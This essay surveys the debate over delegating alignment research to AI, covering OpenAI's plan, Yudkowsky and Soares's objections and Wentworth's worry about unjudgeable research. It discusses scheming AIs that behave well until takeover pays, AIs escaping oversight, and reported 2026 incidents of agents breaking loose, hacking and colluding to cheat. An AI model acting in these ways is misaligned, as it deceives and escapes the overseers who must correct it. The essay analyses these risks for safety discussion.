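# How far alignment pessimists accept AI help with alignment research

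## The plan to have AI do alignment research, and who objects

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations it didn't encounter in training. Current techniques do this fairly well for chatbots and coding assistants. But nobody knows how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. OpenAI, one of the companies trying to build it, has said so publicly.

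Many AI developers hope that AI itself will solve alignment. Under this delegation plan, they would build a system with roughly the research ability of a human expert, trust it enough to put it to work on alignment, and use its results to align later, stronger systems. The plan's harshest critics are alignment pessimists, people who think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would very probably escape human control, with disastrous results. Several of these critics would still accept some help from AI, but they don't all agree on how much.

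### Why trial and error may not be enough

Engineers mostly make things safe by watching them fail and fixing what broke. Machine learning relies on this method more than most fields do, because nobody writes a modern model's behaviour by hand. A training algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. The developers then find faults in what the model does and train it again. The main alignment technique of recent years, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also works this way. People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people would rate highly.

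RLHF needs raters who can tell good work from bad. A rater can judge whether an email is polite, but probably can't judge a design for a machine that no human engineer understands. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a worse problem in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published in March 2023. If the first attempt at a superhuman system goes wrong and the system kills everyone, no one will be left to learn from the mistake.

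The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky works, calls this the problem of the "first critical try". MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from 2025, explains why testing beforehand doesn't remove it. If an AI has goals its makers didn't intend, behaving well is its best policy while it is too weak to take over, since bad behaviour would only get it retrained or shut down. Researchers call it scheming when an AI behaves well to gain trust while pursuing other goals. A scheming AI and an honest one look alike in every test where a takeover is impossible. MIRI compares such tests to watching someone play a board game, when they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse power. A good theory might predict how an AI that behaves well in tests would act once it had a real chance to seize control, but nobody can check that theory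 under those conditions without risking a takeover.

It is hard to deny that some such step exists, but how large it has to be is much less clear. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and that nobody needed to know yet. He said the problem to solve was aligning the next model, which would be only somewhat more capable than the current one. If the steps are small, most of what developers learn from one model should carry over to the next. A pessimist will reply that some model in the sequence will be the first that could take over if it tried, and that the methods have to work on that model on the first try, however small the step that led to it.

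### The plan as OpenAI stated it

Leike had proposed the delegation plan in March 2022 as a "minimal viable product" (MVP) for alignment, a start-up term for the simplest version good enough to be useful. People might not be able to find a full solution to alignment unaided, so Leike picked a smaller target, an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. It would not have to be smarter than the best experts, because it could work faster and try many things at once, and people could pick the best of a hundred or a million ideas. Leike admitted that such a system might speed up AI progress more than safety, since day-to-day alignment research looks a lot like day-to-day machine-learning research, and a system able to do the first could probably do the second. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) later adopted the term in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*,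 using "alignment MVP" for AI that safely does this research at or above the level of top human experts.

In August 2022 OpenAI made the idea company strategy in *Our approach to alignment research*, which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The plan has three parts, each meant to make up for the limits of the one before. The first is RLHF. OpenAI reported that people preferred InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to an ordinary model a hundred times its size. But human feedback stops working once the work is too hard for people to judge, so the second part trains AI systems to help them judge it. In one test a model wrote critical comments on summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The third part is to delegate alignment research to AI. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would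 be very hard to find. It proposed instead to build a system that could make alignment progress faster and better than humans can. People would shift from producing research to reviewing it, until they could "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor required for alignment research".

OpenAI gave several reasons to think this could work. It argued that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it. The AI would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and a narrower system like that should be easier to align than a general one. OpenAI also argued that language models had already absorbed a lot about human values from the internet, and that they weren't independent agents with their own goals. That last reason is weaker now, because developers have since put great effort into training language models to act as agents.

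The same document ends with a list of limitations, one of which comes close to conceding the pessimists' case. OpenAI wrote that an AI might have to be well aligned already before anyone could safely use it for this research, even if it was only just good enough to be useful, in which case "we won't get much help from our own systems". So the two sides agreed early on about what would make the plan fail, but disagreed about how likely that was.

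The plan is circular in that it needs an aligned AI to find out how to align AI. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (2023) compares this to starting a car engine, which has to be turning before it can run, so a small electric motor turns it first. Existing methods would align a weak research assistant, the assistant would help improve the methods, and the better methods would align a stronger assistant. The plan depends on the first assistant being easier to align than superintelligence, since otherwise developers would have two unsolved problems instead of one.

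### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI gave the plan a team, a budget and a deadline. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company acknowledged that it had no way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI, and that its current techniques would not scale to one because people couldn't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The new team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment research with little human direction. OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and align superintelligence step by step.

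To align this first researcher, OpenAI planned to train it using a method in which AI helped judge work too difficult for people to judge alone, then run automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, and counted a solution as complete only if it came with evidence that convinced other researchers.

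How much of the work was AI supposed to do? In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike described handing research over task by task, until AI did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. He also spoke of automated researchers doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week. The 2023 essay with the car engine checks these figures with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a fraction $p$ of the work instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes

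$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

times as fast. At 99% that is 100 times. At 99.9% it is 1,000 times, or about 19 years of research a week. A thousand years a week would take a speed-up of 52,000, and so the automation of about 99.998% of the work. Leike may have been counting hours of AI labour and not finished progress, in which case the numbers don't conflict.

If a paper takes 100 hours to write and a person needs one hour to read and judge it, having AI do all the writing makes research at most about 100 times as fast, because the hour of human reading remains. A developer who wants more speed from the delegation plan has to reduce human checking, either by having people read less or by letting AI do the judging too.

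The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

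That complaint concerned the most concrete promise of the launch, to give the problem 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, interviewed half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All of them said that the team never got close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One said the company had never settled whether the pledge meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or next to nothing until a large final instalment. These people spoke anonymously and disagreed about when the trouble began, but their main point matches what Leike said under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

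The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the team never had the computing power for its more ambitious ideas. The broken budget promise doesn't show whether an automated alignment researcher would have worked, but it does count against the assumption that a company in commercial competition will pay for the careful version of the plan. MIRI uses it that way, as part of a case that AI laboratories aren't treating the problem seriously.

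### The objectors, and the "homework" they object to

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares are the best-known opponents of the delegation plan. In 2025, MIRI held that the chance of human extinction is above 90% unless governments respond aggressively, and that plans to use unaligned AI to align superintelligence are unsound. It wants an enforced halt to the development of more capable general AI.

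John Wentworth, an alignment researcher outside MIRI, has a different worry. He argued in 2025 that disaster is more likely to come from slop, meaning research that convinces its reviewers but is wrong or useless, without anyone intending to deceive. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly a researcher at MIRI, works on enhancing human intelligence by biological or technical means, such as embryo selection, so that smarter people can take on problems like alignment. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that alignment would not be solved in a few years and that he too would hope for enhancement to work in the time a pause might provide.

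These differences affect what help each of them could accept. Someone who mainly fears scheming might accept help from an AI too weak to scheme. That would not reassure someone who mainly fears slop, because even an honest AI can produce slop.

The critics' favourite phrase for the plan comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in TIME that OpenAI's intention was to "make some future AI do our AI alignment homework". The joke is that a pupil who gets someone else to do the exercises never learns enough to check the answers. People on both sides now use the phrase, often loosely, for anything from an AI that tidies a researcher's code to an AI that runs the whole field.

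MIRI's first public response to the plan was friendlier than the joke. After OpenAI published its approach in 2022, Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, wrote a post at Yudkowsky's prompting, and Soares helped edit it and endorsed it. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach, which the post called a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. Bensinger explained that writing a plan down forces a project to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice contradictions and revise the plan as evidence comes in. He challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither had a plan, even a secret one. OpenAI's list of limitations supports Bensinger's argument, because it states an assumption that critics could then attack, namely that a model can be useful for alignment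 research before it is dangerous.

AI assistance can be seen as a scale. At the low end, AI writes and debugs code for experiments that people have designed. A little further up, it monitors other models for cheating, or searches their internals for patterns that a person then inspects. These uses are ordinary practice in late 2026, when developers rely on coding agents for much of their software and use models to monitor and interpret other models. Higher up, people specify what a training method must achieve and AI invents the method. Above that, people give AI a vague goal, such as "make models more honest", and it has to work out what would count as progress. At the top, people hand over the whole research programme, including most of the checking, and ask only that the next system be aligned.

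Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to a little AI help with alignment research, and even OpenAI's 2022 plan kept people as reviewers. They disagree about how much help to accept before stopping, and about whether the reason to stop is that the AI might be dangerous by then or that people might no longer be able to tell whether its answers are right.

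## Why Yudkowsky and Soares reject AI alignment researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares give both reasons, and they put the danger first. Their fullest statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025. In chapter 11, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, they ask whether people could have AI solve alignment for them. Their main example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had closed by the time the book appeared. In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they write that one of the people behind the team went to Anthropic, a rival company, and that Anthropic now seems to make the same idea central to its own strategy.

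Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two versions of superalignment. The weak version uses AI for parts of the work, above all for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In the strong version, AI solves alignment itself. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, they accept that AI could help with interpretability but add that seeing a problem isn't the same as being able to fix it. They argue mainly against the strong version.

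### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the case against strong superalignment runs as follows.

1. The best human researchers can't solve alignment with anything like their present knowledge, in the time they have.
2. An AI that could solve it would therefore have to be better at the problem than the best humans.
3. An AI that good is dangerous unless somebody has already aligned it.
4. Nobody has a ground truth, meaning a reliable source of right answers, with which to train an AI for alignment work alone, and nobody can check whether its proposal is safe.
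5. If people act on a bad proposal and build a misaligned superintelligence, they don't get another try.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that delegating alignment research to AI requires an aligned AI of genius-level ability before anyone knows how to align one. They add in their book that a merely human-level AI wouldn't help, and that if it were honest, it would answer a request to solve alignment with this same argument.

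Yudkowsky thinks people could find the ideas needed for alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. With that book, he thinks, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of a simple idea that took decades to find is the ReLU, a component of neural networks that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Before it, most researchers used a more complicated function that worked much worse.

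If researchers are only short of time, the automated researcher that Leike wanted might be enough, since many copies of it could do a century of thinking in weeks. But in another part of the supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that when humans believe they have a solution, their belief isn't good evidence that they do, because humans aren't intelligent enough. If so, more thinking of the same quality would mostly produce more false solutions. It also wouldn't provide a century of retries, since the retries Yudkowsky has in mind would involve building dangerous systems and watching what they do. Enough copies might also be dangerous as a group. In 2023, to convey what people would face, Yudkowsky described a billion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann thinking at 10,000 times human speed.

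These are decent replies, but they depend on a guess about what alignment research lacks. If enough patient workers could solve alignment, then its being too hard for us wouldn't mean that it needs something smarter than us, and much of the argument that follows would fail too.

The claim that such an AI would be dangerous is also empirical, and the argument depends on it. The delegation plan is meant to produce an AI that surpasses the best alignment researchers but can't or won't do harm. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can build one, mainly because he thinks an AI can't gain one narrow ability without gaining related ones. In *AGI Ruin* he compares hoping for such an AI to hoping for a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Separating helpful abilities from dangerous ones seems particularly hard in alignment, because a researcher who wants to stop AI systems from deceiving their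 overseers has to understand how such a deception would work and what the overseers would miss. Developers also can't assume that training has given the AI good motives. MIRI argues that current methods shape what a model does, but that developers have no way to give it a particular goal or verify that it has that goal.

The lack of ground truth also rules out training an AI that specializes in alignment. A chess program can learn from wins and losses because the rules determine who won. In alignment, the closest thing to a score is a person's opinion of the output, and Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin* that an AI can earn a high opinion either by doing good work or by fooling the person. Training on that opinion therefore rewards both.

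Developers would have less need to check an AI's alignment proposals if they could trust the AI. If they had a reliable test, they could keep an untrustworthy AI isolated and use only the proposals that passed. Yudkowsky doubts that isolation would hold, because he thinks an AI much smarter than its operators could probably escape just by producing text for them to read. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares treat the difficulty of checking as a secondary argument. They argue that catching flawed proposals doesn't stop the AI from making them, so developers who reject every proposal with a visible flaw and ask for another will eventually get one whose flaws they can't see.

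To use made-up numbers, suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of which are sound, and the reviewers accept all 10 and catch 90% of the flawed ones. They would still accept 99 flawed proposals. This assumes the AI isn't trying to fool the reviewers; if it were, it would put its flaws where they were least likely to notice them.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an invented story to show what they think would happen to any warning signs. An early AI that hasn't yet thought of deceiving its operators keeps telling them that it will betray them once it matures. The company decides that alarmist writing has contaminated the training data, and trains the AI to stop saying such things. After enough rounds, the company has more or less taught the AI to deceive. This mechanism is plausible. MIRI similarly argues that if developers use interpretability tools to reject models with dangerous-looking thoughts,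 training may favour models whose dangerous thoughts the tools miss.

The remaining premise, that there is no second try, is partly true by definition, since humans could not try again after going extinct. It also depends on an empirical question, which is how much the decisive system would differ from earlier ones. If it differed very little, or if a misaligned superintelligence did only limited damage, developers could act on a bad proposal, see it fail and ask for a better one. The problems described in the rest of the argument would then be expensive but recoverable.

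### The alchemists

The title of chapter 11 comes from a comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares use to explain why clever, sincere people can be wrong about having a solution. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold. Some became convinced that they knew how, though no recipe of heating and mixing could have worked, because chemical reactions don't turn one element into another. Nuclear physics can do it, by knocking three protons out of the lead nucleus. (Yudkowsky and Soares write "neutrons", but lead that loses only neutrons is still lead.)

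In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that feeling enlightened about gold and being able to make it should surely feel like different states of mind. A careful enough person could in principle tell them apart, but the alchemists couldn't. Scientists in general get attached to their theories and give them up only after the evidence has contradicted them many times, if at all. This usually does little harm, because an alchemist whose experiment fails loses only some lead. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers are in the same position but don't have that margin for error.

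The comparison with alchemy counts against delegating alignment research to AI as well as against human researchers, because handing a problem to a better mind helps only if you can recognise success. An alchemist who hired a cleverer alchemist could have tested the metal without understanding the recipe, since goldsmiths could tell gold from imitations long before anyone understood atoms. Someone who hires an AI to solve alignment can't test whether the solution works on a superintelligence until one exists.

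The comparison with alchemy is limited because alchemists had no partial successes at making gold, whereas alignment researchers can make chatbots behave much better and can measure the improvement. The two sides disagree, roughly, about whether this improvement is partial progress on alignment or only superficial. As evidence that it is superficial, Yudkowsky and Soares cite plans by prominent people. Elon Musk proposed an AI that seeks the truth, and in 2025 his company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yann LeCun, a leading machine-learning researcher, proposed AI that submits to human laws and guardrails, and said as recently as 2023 that companies would not give agency to systems as hard to control as the present ones, though they have since done so. These examples are embarrassing, but neither man is an alignment researcher, so they are weak evidence of how well specialists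 can tell good plans from bad ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares think at least a few humans can avoid being fooled and get a hard problem right without repeated correction from experience. Einstein, for example, worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before satellites made its effects obvious. This is part of why they would rather give the alignment problem to smarter humans than to AI.

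### From 2021 to 2026

Yudkowsky used to sound more positive about some of the research that the delegation plan relies on. In March 2021 he commented on a draft by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted researchers to practise on models that already knew more than their supervisors in some area. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned a lot about medicine from its training text. Researchers would look for a way for people who knew less medicine than GPT-3 to get the best health advice it could give, and medical experts would then check whether the method had worked.

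Yudkowsky was cautiously in favour of the proposal, mainly because it drew attention to the fact that nobody could find the medical knowledge inside GPT-3 or make the model use it. He said that if such a project looked as good as OpenAI's earlier work on training models to summarise, and Open Philanthropy didn't fund it, he would look for other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it. But he warned that a method that worked on a weak model might not keep working. It might depend on the model being too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or on the tests resembling the later use. He wanted researchers to list such conditions openly. When asked whether a single clean solution might work at every level of ability, he said it wasn't possible, at least not for us.

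This warmth is gone in *AGI Ruin*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Yudkowsky begins by arguing that if one company builds a safe but weak system, another will build a dangerous one soon after. The first company therefore has to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. His stand-in is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

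In item 30 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people can't make an AI's plan for a pivotal act safe by checking it before they carry it out. He reasons that people can't perform a pivotal act today, so the plan must use facts about the world that they don't know, which prevents them from working out everything it would do. If they could work it out, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that no output of an AGI is both checkable by humans and able to save the world.

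Yudkowsky's claim in item 30 is too strong as a general rule about checking, since a chess player can often verify a checkmate that they would never have found. He makes a better point in item 29, that an AI's output takes effect through the real world, which nobody fully understands. A chessboard has no hidden parts, whereas a plan to change the course of AI development would work through governments, companies and possibly new technology. An alignment proposal falls somewhere in between, and Yudkowsky doesn't say in item 30 exactly where.

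In the same list, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that completed its task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks present methods can't achieve even that.

In early 2023, in a question session after Yudkowsky's interview with the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, one of the hosts asked him whether people could ask a reasonably intelligent AI how to solve alignment. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could answer if it wanted to, but that getting it to want to would require having already solved alignment. He added that alignment is one of the hardest jobs one could try to align an AI to do, because the AI has to think about AI technology, human beings, people who might try to break the system, and the possible behaviour of other superintelligences. He said that if he had to use an AI for something, he would pick a narrower engineering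 problem such as nanotechnology, which mostly requires thinking about physics and chemistry. He also thought it would be easier to catch an AI lying about the strength of sapphire than about alignment.

Someone could agree that alignment is the wrong subject to start with and still believe that AI is safe enough to design materials. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on a different objection, the general danger of any AI that could outthink humanity's geniuses.

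Their alternative changed more than their diagnosis did. In 2022 Yudkowsky was looking for some large task that a first powerful AI might do safely. He mentioned that only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the time limit, but he didn't build a plan around one. By 2025 he and Soares were campaigning for a halt, and they considered making humans smarter the most promising of several things to try afterwards. They had also stated explicitly which kinds of AI help they could accept. Throughout, they believed that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave, and that finding out by trying is too dangerous.

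Yudkowsky still held this view in August 2026, when he debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution and formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expected superalignment to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's wording leaves open that a very different sort of institution, with more time or better people, might succeed.

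The following month, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed the year since the book's publication. By its account, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and got onto the internet, and in July agents hacked other companies. It also describes large groups of agents working together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. If that account is right, companies were getting useful work from AI agents well before they could make the agents behave. But people noticed and survived these failures, and believers in step-by-step progress have always said that developers would learn something from early failures.

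### Does the argument need a sudden leap?

Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why there should be a sharp divide between AI weak enough to study safely and AI powerful enough to be a point of no return. Perhaps they expect machine intelligence to rise sharply after some threshold, as human intelligence did after our ancestors' brains grew, but nobody knows that it will. If ability rises in small steps, Leike's approach of aligning only the next model could keep working.

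Yudkowsky does expect fast gains, and he says so in *AGI Ruin*. But the argument doesn't need them, because small changes in ability can produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose an AI has goals its makers didn't intend. On its own scale, a successful takeover is worth 1, a failed attempt is worth 0, and continuing to obey is worth $s$, somewhere in between. If an attempt would succeed with probability $p$, then trying is worth more than obeying only when

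$$p > s.$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.5. As the AI improves, $p$ might climb from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 while the AI keeps obeying, so its makers would see four well-behaved generations. When $p$ then passes 0.5, the AI stops obeying, although the last step in ability was no bigger than the others. Yudkowsky makes this point in *AGI Ruin*, where he says that an AI first seriously considers a takeover when it expects to win. Kraus reports that in the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier tests to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth.

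Some of the support for such a threshold comes from people who aren't pessimists. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that problems seem especially likely when AI goes from being less powerful than humans to more powerful, because the range of things it could do, including hiding its actions, then grows radically.

Yudkowsky also argues that, even if progress is gradual, a more capable AI might start deceiving its developers before all the other alignment problems have appeared. If this happened after about half of the problems had appeared, developers would first encounter the rest in systems that might already be hiding things from them. He admits that researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but says they would have to predict all the dangerous ones and produce them realistically enough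 for the solutions to carry over.

The calculation above assumes a patient AI with stable goals and a good estimate of its own chances. Real systems may be much messier, and the agents of 2026 evidently didn't wait until they could win. An AI that tries too early and fails gives its makers a warning and a case to study. If most misaligned systems are like that, gradual progress gives developers many chances to learn before the decisive one. Yudkowsky answers that a problem may come back at a higher level of ability after a first patch has suppressed it. That is possible, but it's a prediction about how well patches carry over from one generation to the next, and the outcome could vary by problem.

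So gradual progress doesn't refute the argument, but it makes near-certainty harder to defend. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once gave the journalist Kevin Roose a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. An estimate that high requires near-certainty about all five premises and about Yudkowsky's further prediction that patches made on weaker systems will fail at the decisive step. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Joshua Clymer accepts that an AI takeover is plausible, but not that Yudkowsky has shown it to be nearly inevitable. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* supposed that Yudkowsky had more detailed intuitions behind such confidence, but complained that other people couldn't examine them.

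## The objection that nobody could judge the research

Several critics think people would be bad at judging whether an AI's answers to alignment problems were right, even if the AI had no hidden goals and did its honest best on every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument against using AI for this work would not apply to such an AI, but this objection still would.

### The ignorant client

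In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment research to an AI will be limited more by their own ignorance than by any weakness in the AI. He compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

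An ignorant client can't say what they need and may misunderstand what they get. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. Models at the time mostly continued text in a plausible way, so the answer is whatever would usually follow that question on the internet. A colleague with interpretability tools confirms that the model is only predicting text and isn't plotting anything. Their boss trusts the answer because the model isn't lying, although nothing about predicting text this way makes the answer true. Wentworth expected at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to see through this mistake, and expected real mistakes to be subtler. The example is dated, since developers now train models hard to answer questions. But it is still easy to imagine a team ruling out the one failure it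 has thought of and concluding that nothing is wrong.

The client also can't choose a good expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that a company run by people without taste can't hire good designers, because it can't tell from a portfolio who is good. With AI, choosing an expert means choosing which behaviour to reward in training. If the raters can't tell an expert on alignment from a confident amateur, they will reward both.

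Worst of all, the client may not notice that the job has gone wrong, in which case trial and error can't help.

Wentworth's remedy is for anyone who hopes to outsource alignment to become more expert in it first, specifically in aligning systems much smarter than people. Better interfaces would prevent some misunderstandings, but their designers would need to know which misunderstandings to prevent. He doubts that anyone will fully understand the subject soon, but partial knowledge would still help somewhat. So he doesn't rule out AI help, as long as the people using it understand enough to judge it.

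### People buy expert work all the time

Commenters replied that the same argument would imply that ordinary office work can't be delegated. Most office workers do mental work for someone else, often someone who couldn't do it themselves, and this works because checking a job is usually easier than doing it.

Wentworth answered that when outsourcing works, something else usually explains it. Often the buyer could have done the work, sometimes the buyer only wants to keep up appearances, and sometimes the product is fairly standard and other experts keep the seller honest. Placebos easily fool patients, for instance, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. His example of custom work was a customer-tracking app that his uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write. The app is a mess. A commenter pointed out that people can see an app is slow and full of bugs without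 knowing programming. Wentworth agreed, and said his uncle had noticed. But his uncle couldn't tell in advance which developers were competent, and couldn't afford to keep paying for whole apps until he found one who was.

Wentworth found Apple and Boeing harder to explain, because their chief executives could not design an iPhone or an airliner. He guessed that Steve Jobs could have done almost any part of the work at Apple, and that Boeing's planes are probably far from the best possible. Even if they are, they fly safely enough to be useful, and an alignment method that was far from the best possible might also be good enough.

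Another commenter said that outsourcing works when a non-expert can easily see whether the project succeeded, which seems to me the best account. John F. Kennedy could have offered a prize for a Moon landing without knowing any rocketry, since everyone could see whether the astronauts came back. Louis XV had plenty of money but couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine, because nobody had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. Aligning a superintelligence is closer to the smallpox case.

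The same commenter concluded from this that if nobody can check alignment research, the objection gives no reason to prefer research by people over research by AI systems. Wentworth replied that human expertise isn't fixed, and that people who work on the problem themselves get better at checking other people's answers. That is a reasonable reply, but it means the critics have to show more than that alignment research is hard to judge. They need a reason why research by AI systems would be harder to judge than research by people, or why delegating would stop people from learning.

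A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay defended the principle that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argued, someone who had solved alignment would be no more convincing than someone who hadn't. The reviewer thought a very cautious developer might benefit from outsourcing research to AI if it took one step at a time and thought at length about each proposal, but that a reckless developer would consult its AI and then carry on with a reckless plan.

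### Slop, and "garbage in, garbage out"

Wentworth worries about slop, research that is convincing but wrong. It does more harm than ordinary bad work because reviewers don't throw it away. A commenter on an essay by Joshua Clymer described this problem when using language models for mathematics and unusual algorithms. The output looked right so often that finding and fixing the mistakes seemed to take longer than starting from scratch.

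Wei Dai (2026), a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, distinguishes an AI that doesn't really try to solve alignment from one that tries hard but isn't good enough. Dai suspects the second could be more dangerous. Users can see when a model cuts corners, because it does so on easy tasks too. If developers fixed that, the models might seem well aligned but still produce wrong solutions to hard problems, and these solutions would look good to both people and the models themselves. People would probably trust such models more than they trust current ones.

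Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) summarises the worry of Yudkowsky and Wentworth as "garbage-in, garbage-out" before answering it. Developers want AI to do this research because they can't do it themselves, but to train the AI they have to grade its work. Since they don't know the right answers, they will tend to give high grades to whatever matches their own mistaken opinions, and the AI will learn to repeat them.

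Developers have the advantage of grading research instead of writing it, but the advantage may be small. Clymer recalls how confused people were in 2021 about whether Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, was right about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Both made reasonable points, and readers had no good way to settle the matter. Alignment research done by AI could be like that, with plausible arguments in every paper and no way to tell which papers are right. Clymer thinks developers can avoid this by grading how an AI changes its mind in response to evidence, provided the AI is already roughly honest. A commenter objected that graders would then reward the appearance of careful reasoning, which slop can also have.

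### The UK AI Security Institute's version

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest statement of the objection. It was written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They would like the delegation plan to work, and they end with a list of research that might fix the problem. They also thank both Leike and Clymer for reviewing or discussing the work. One of the researchers, Geoffrey Irving, who debated Yudkowsky three months later, has since told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies' mix of character training, AI supervision and monitoring could work, though nobody has a strong argument that it will.

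Bowkis and colleagues consider the case where the plan fails but developers are confident that they have aligned the next model. They assume that the AI isn't sabotaging the research, and they leave out the case where nobody finds a solution and everyone knows it.

They imagine a series of agents, in which Agent N and a team of people study how to align the slightly more capable Agent N+1. This research ends with an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that about 99 in 100 models with a 99% estimate really aren't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, Agent N+1 joins the research on Agent N+2. The assessment therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to judge Agent N+1's own research well enough to assess its successor.

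How well people can judge the work depends on the task. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, have clear tests of success. Fuzzy tasks depend on judgement, and experts may disagree about them. Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. Hardly anyone could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise one when they see it. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous ether, which nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Most accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists recovered because experiments kept correcting their mistakes, which has happened less in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

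A safety assessment requires at least two of these dangerous tasks. The first is deciding what a measurement means. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI a real chance to do serious harm, so they run honesty tests, look for warning signs inside the model, or experiment on weaker models. They then have to judge what the results imply about the advanced AI. The second is combining many uncertain results into a single number.

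Even work that looks clearly defined involves judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose what to look for, build a test scenario and interpret an ambiguous transcript. People would still make most of the important judgements early in automation. Later, agents would invent the research methods and measures of success and write more and more of the safety assessment, leaving people with about as much contact with the research as a funding body has with the work it pays for.

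A commenter thought all of this addressed the wrong goal, because many people hope AI will build a whole theory of minds from the ground up, which is much more than testing the next model. But somebody would have to judge that theory too, and judging it would probably be a fuzzier task than any of the others.

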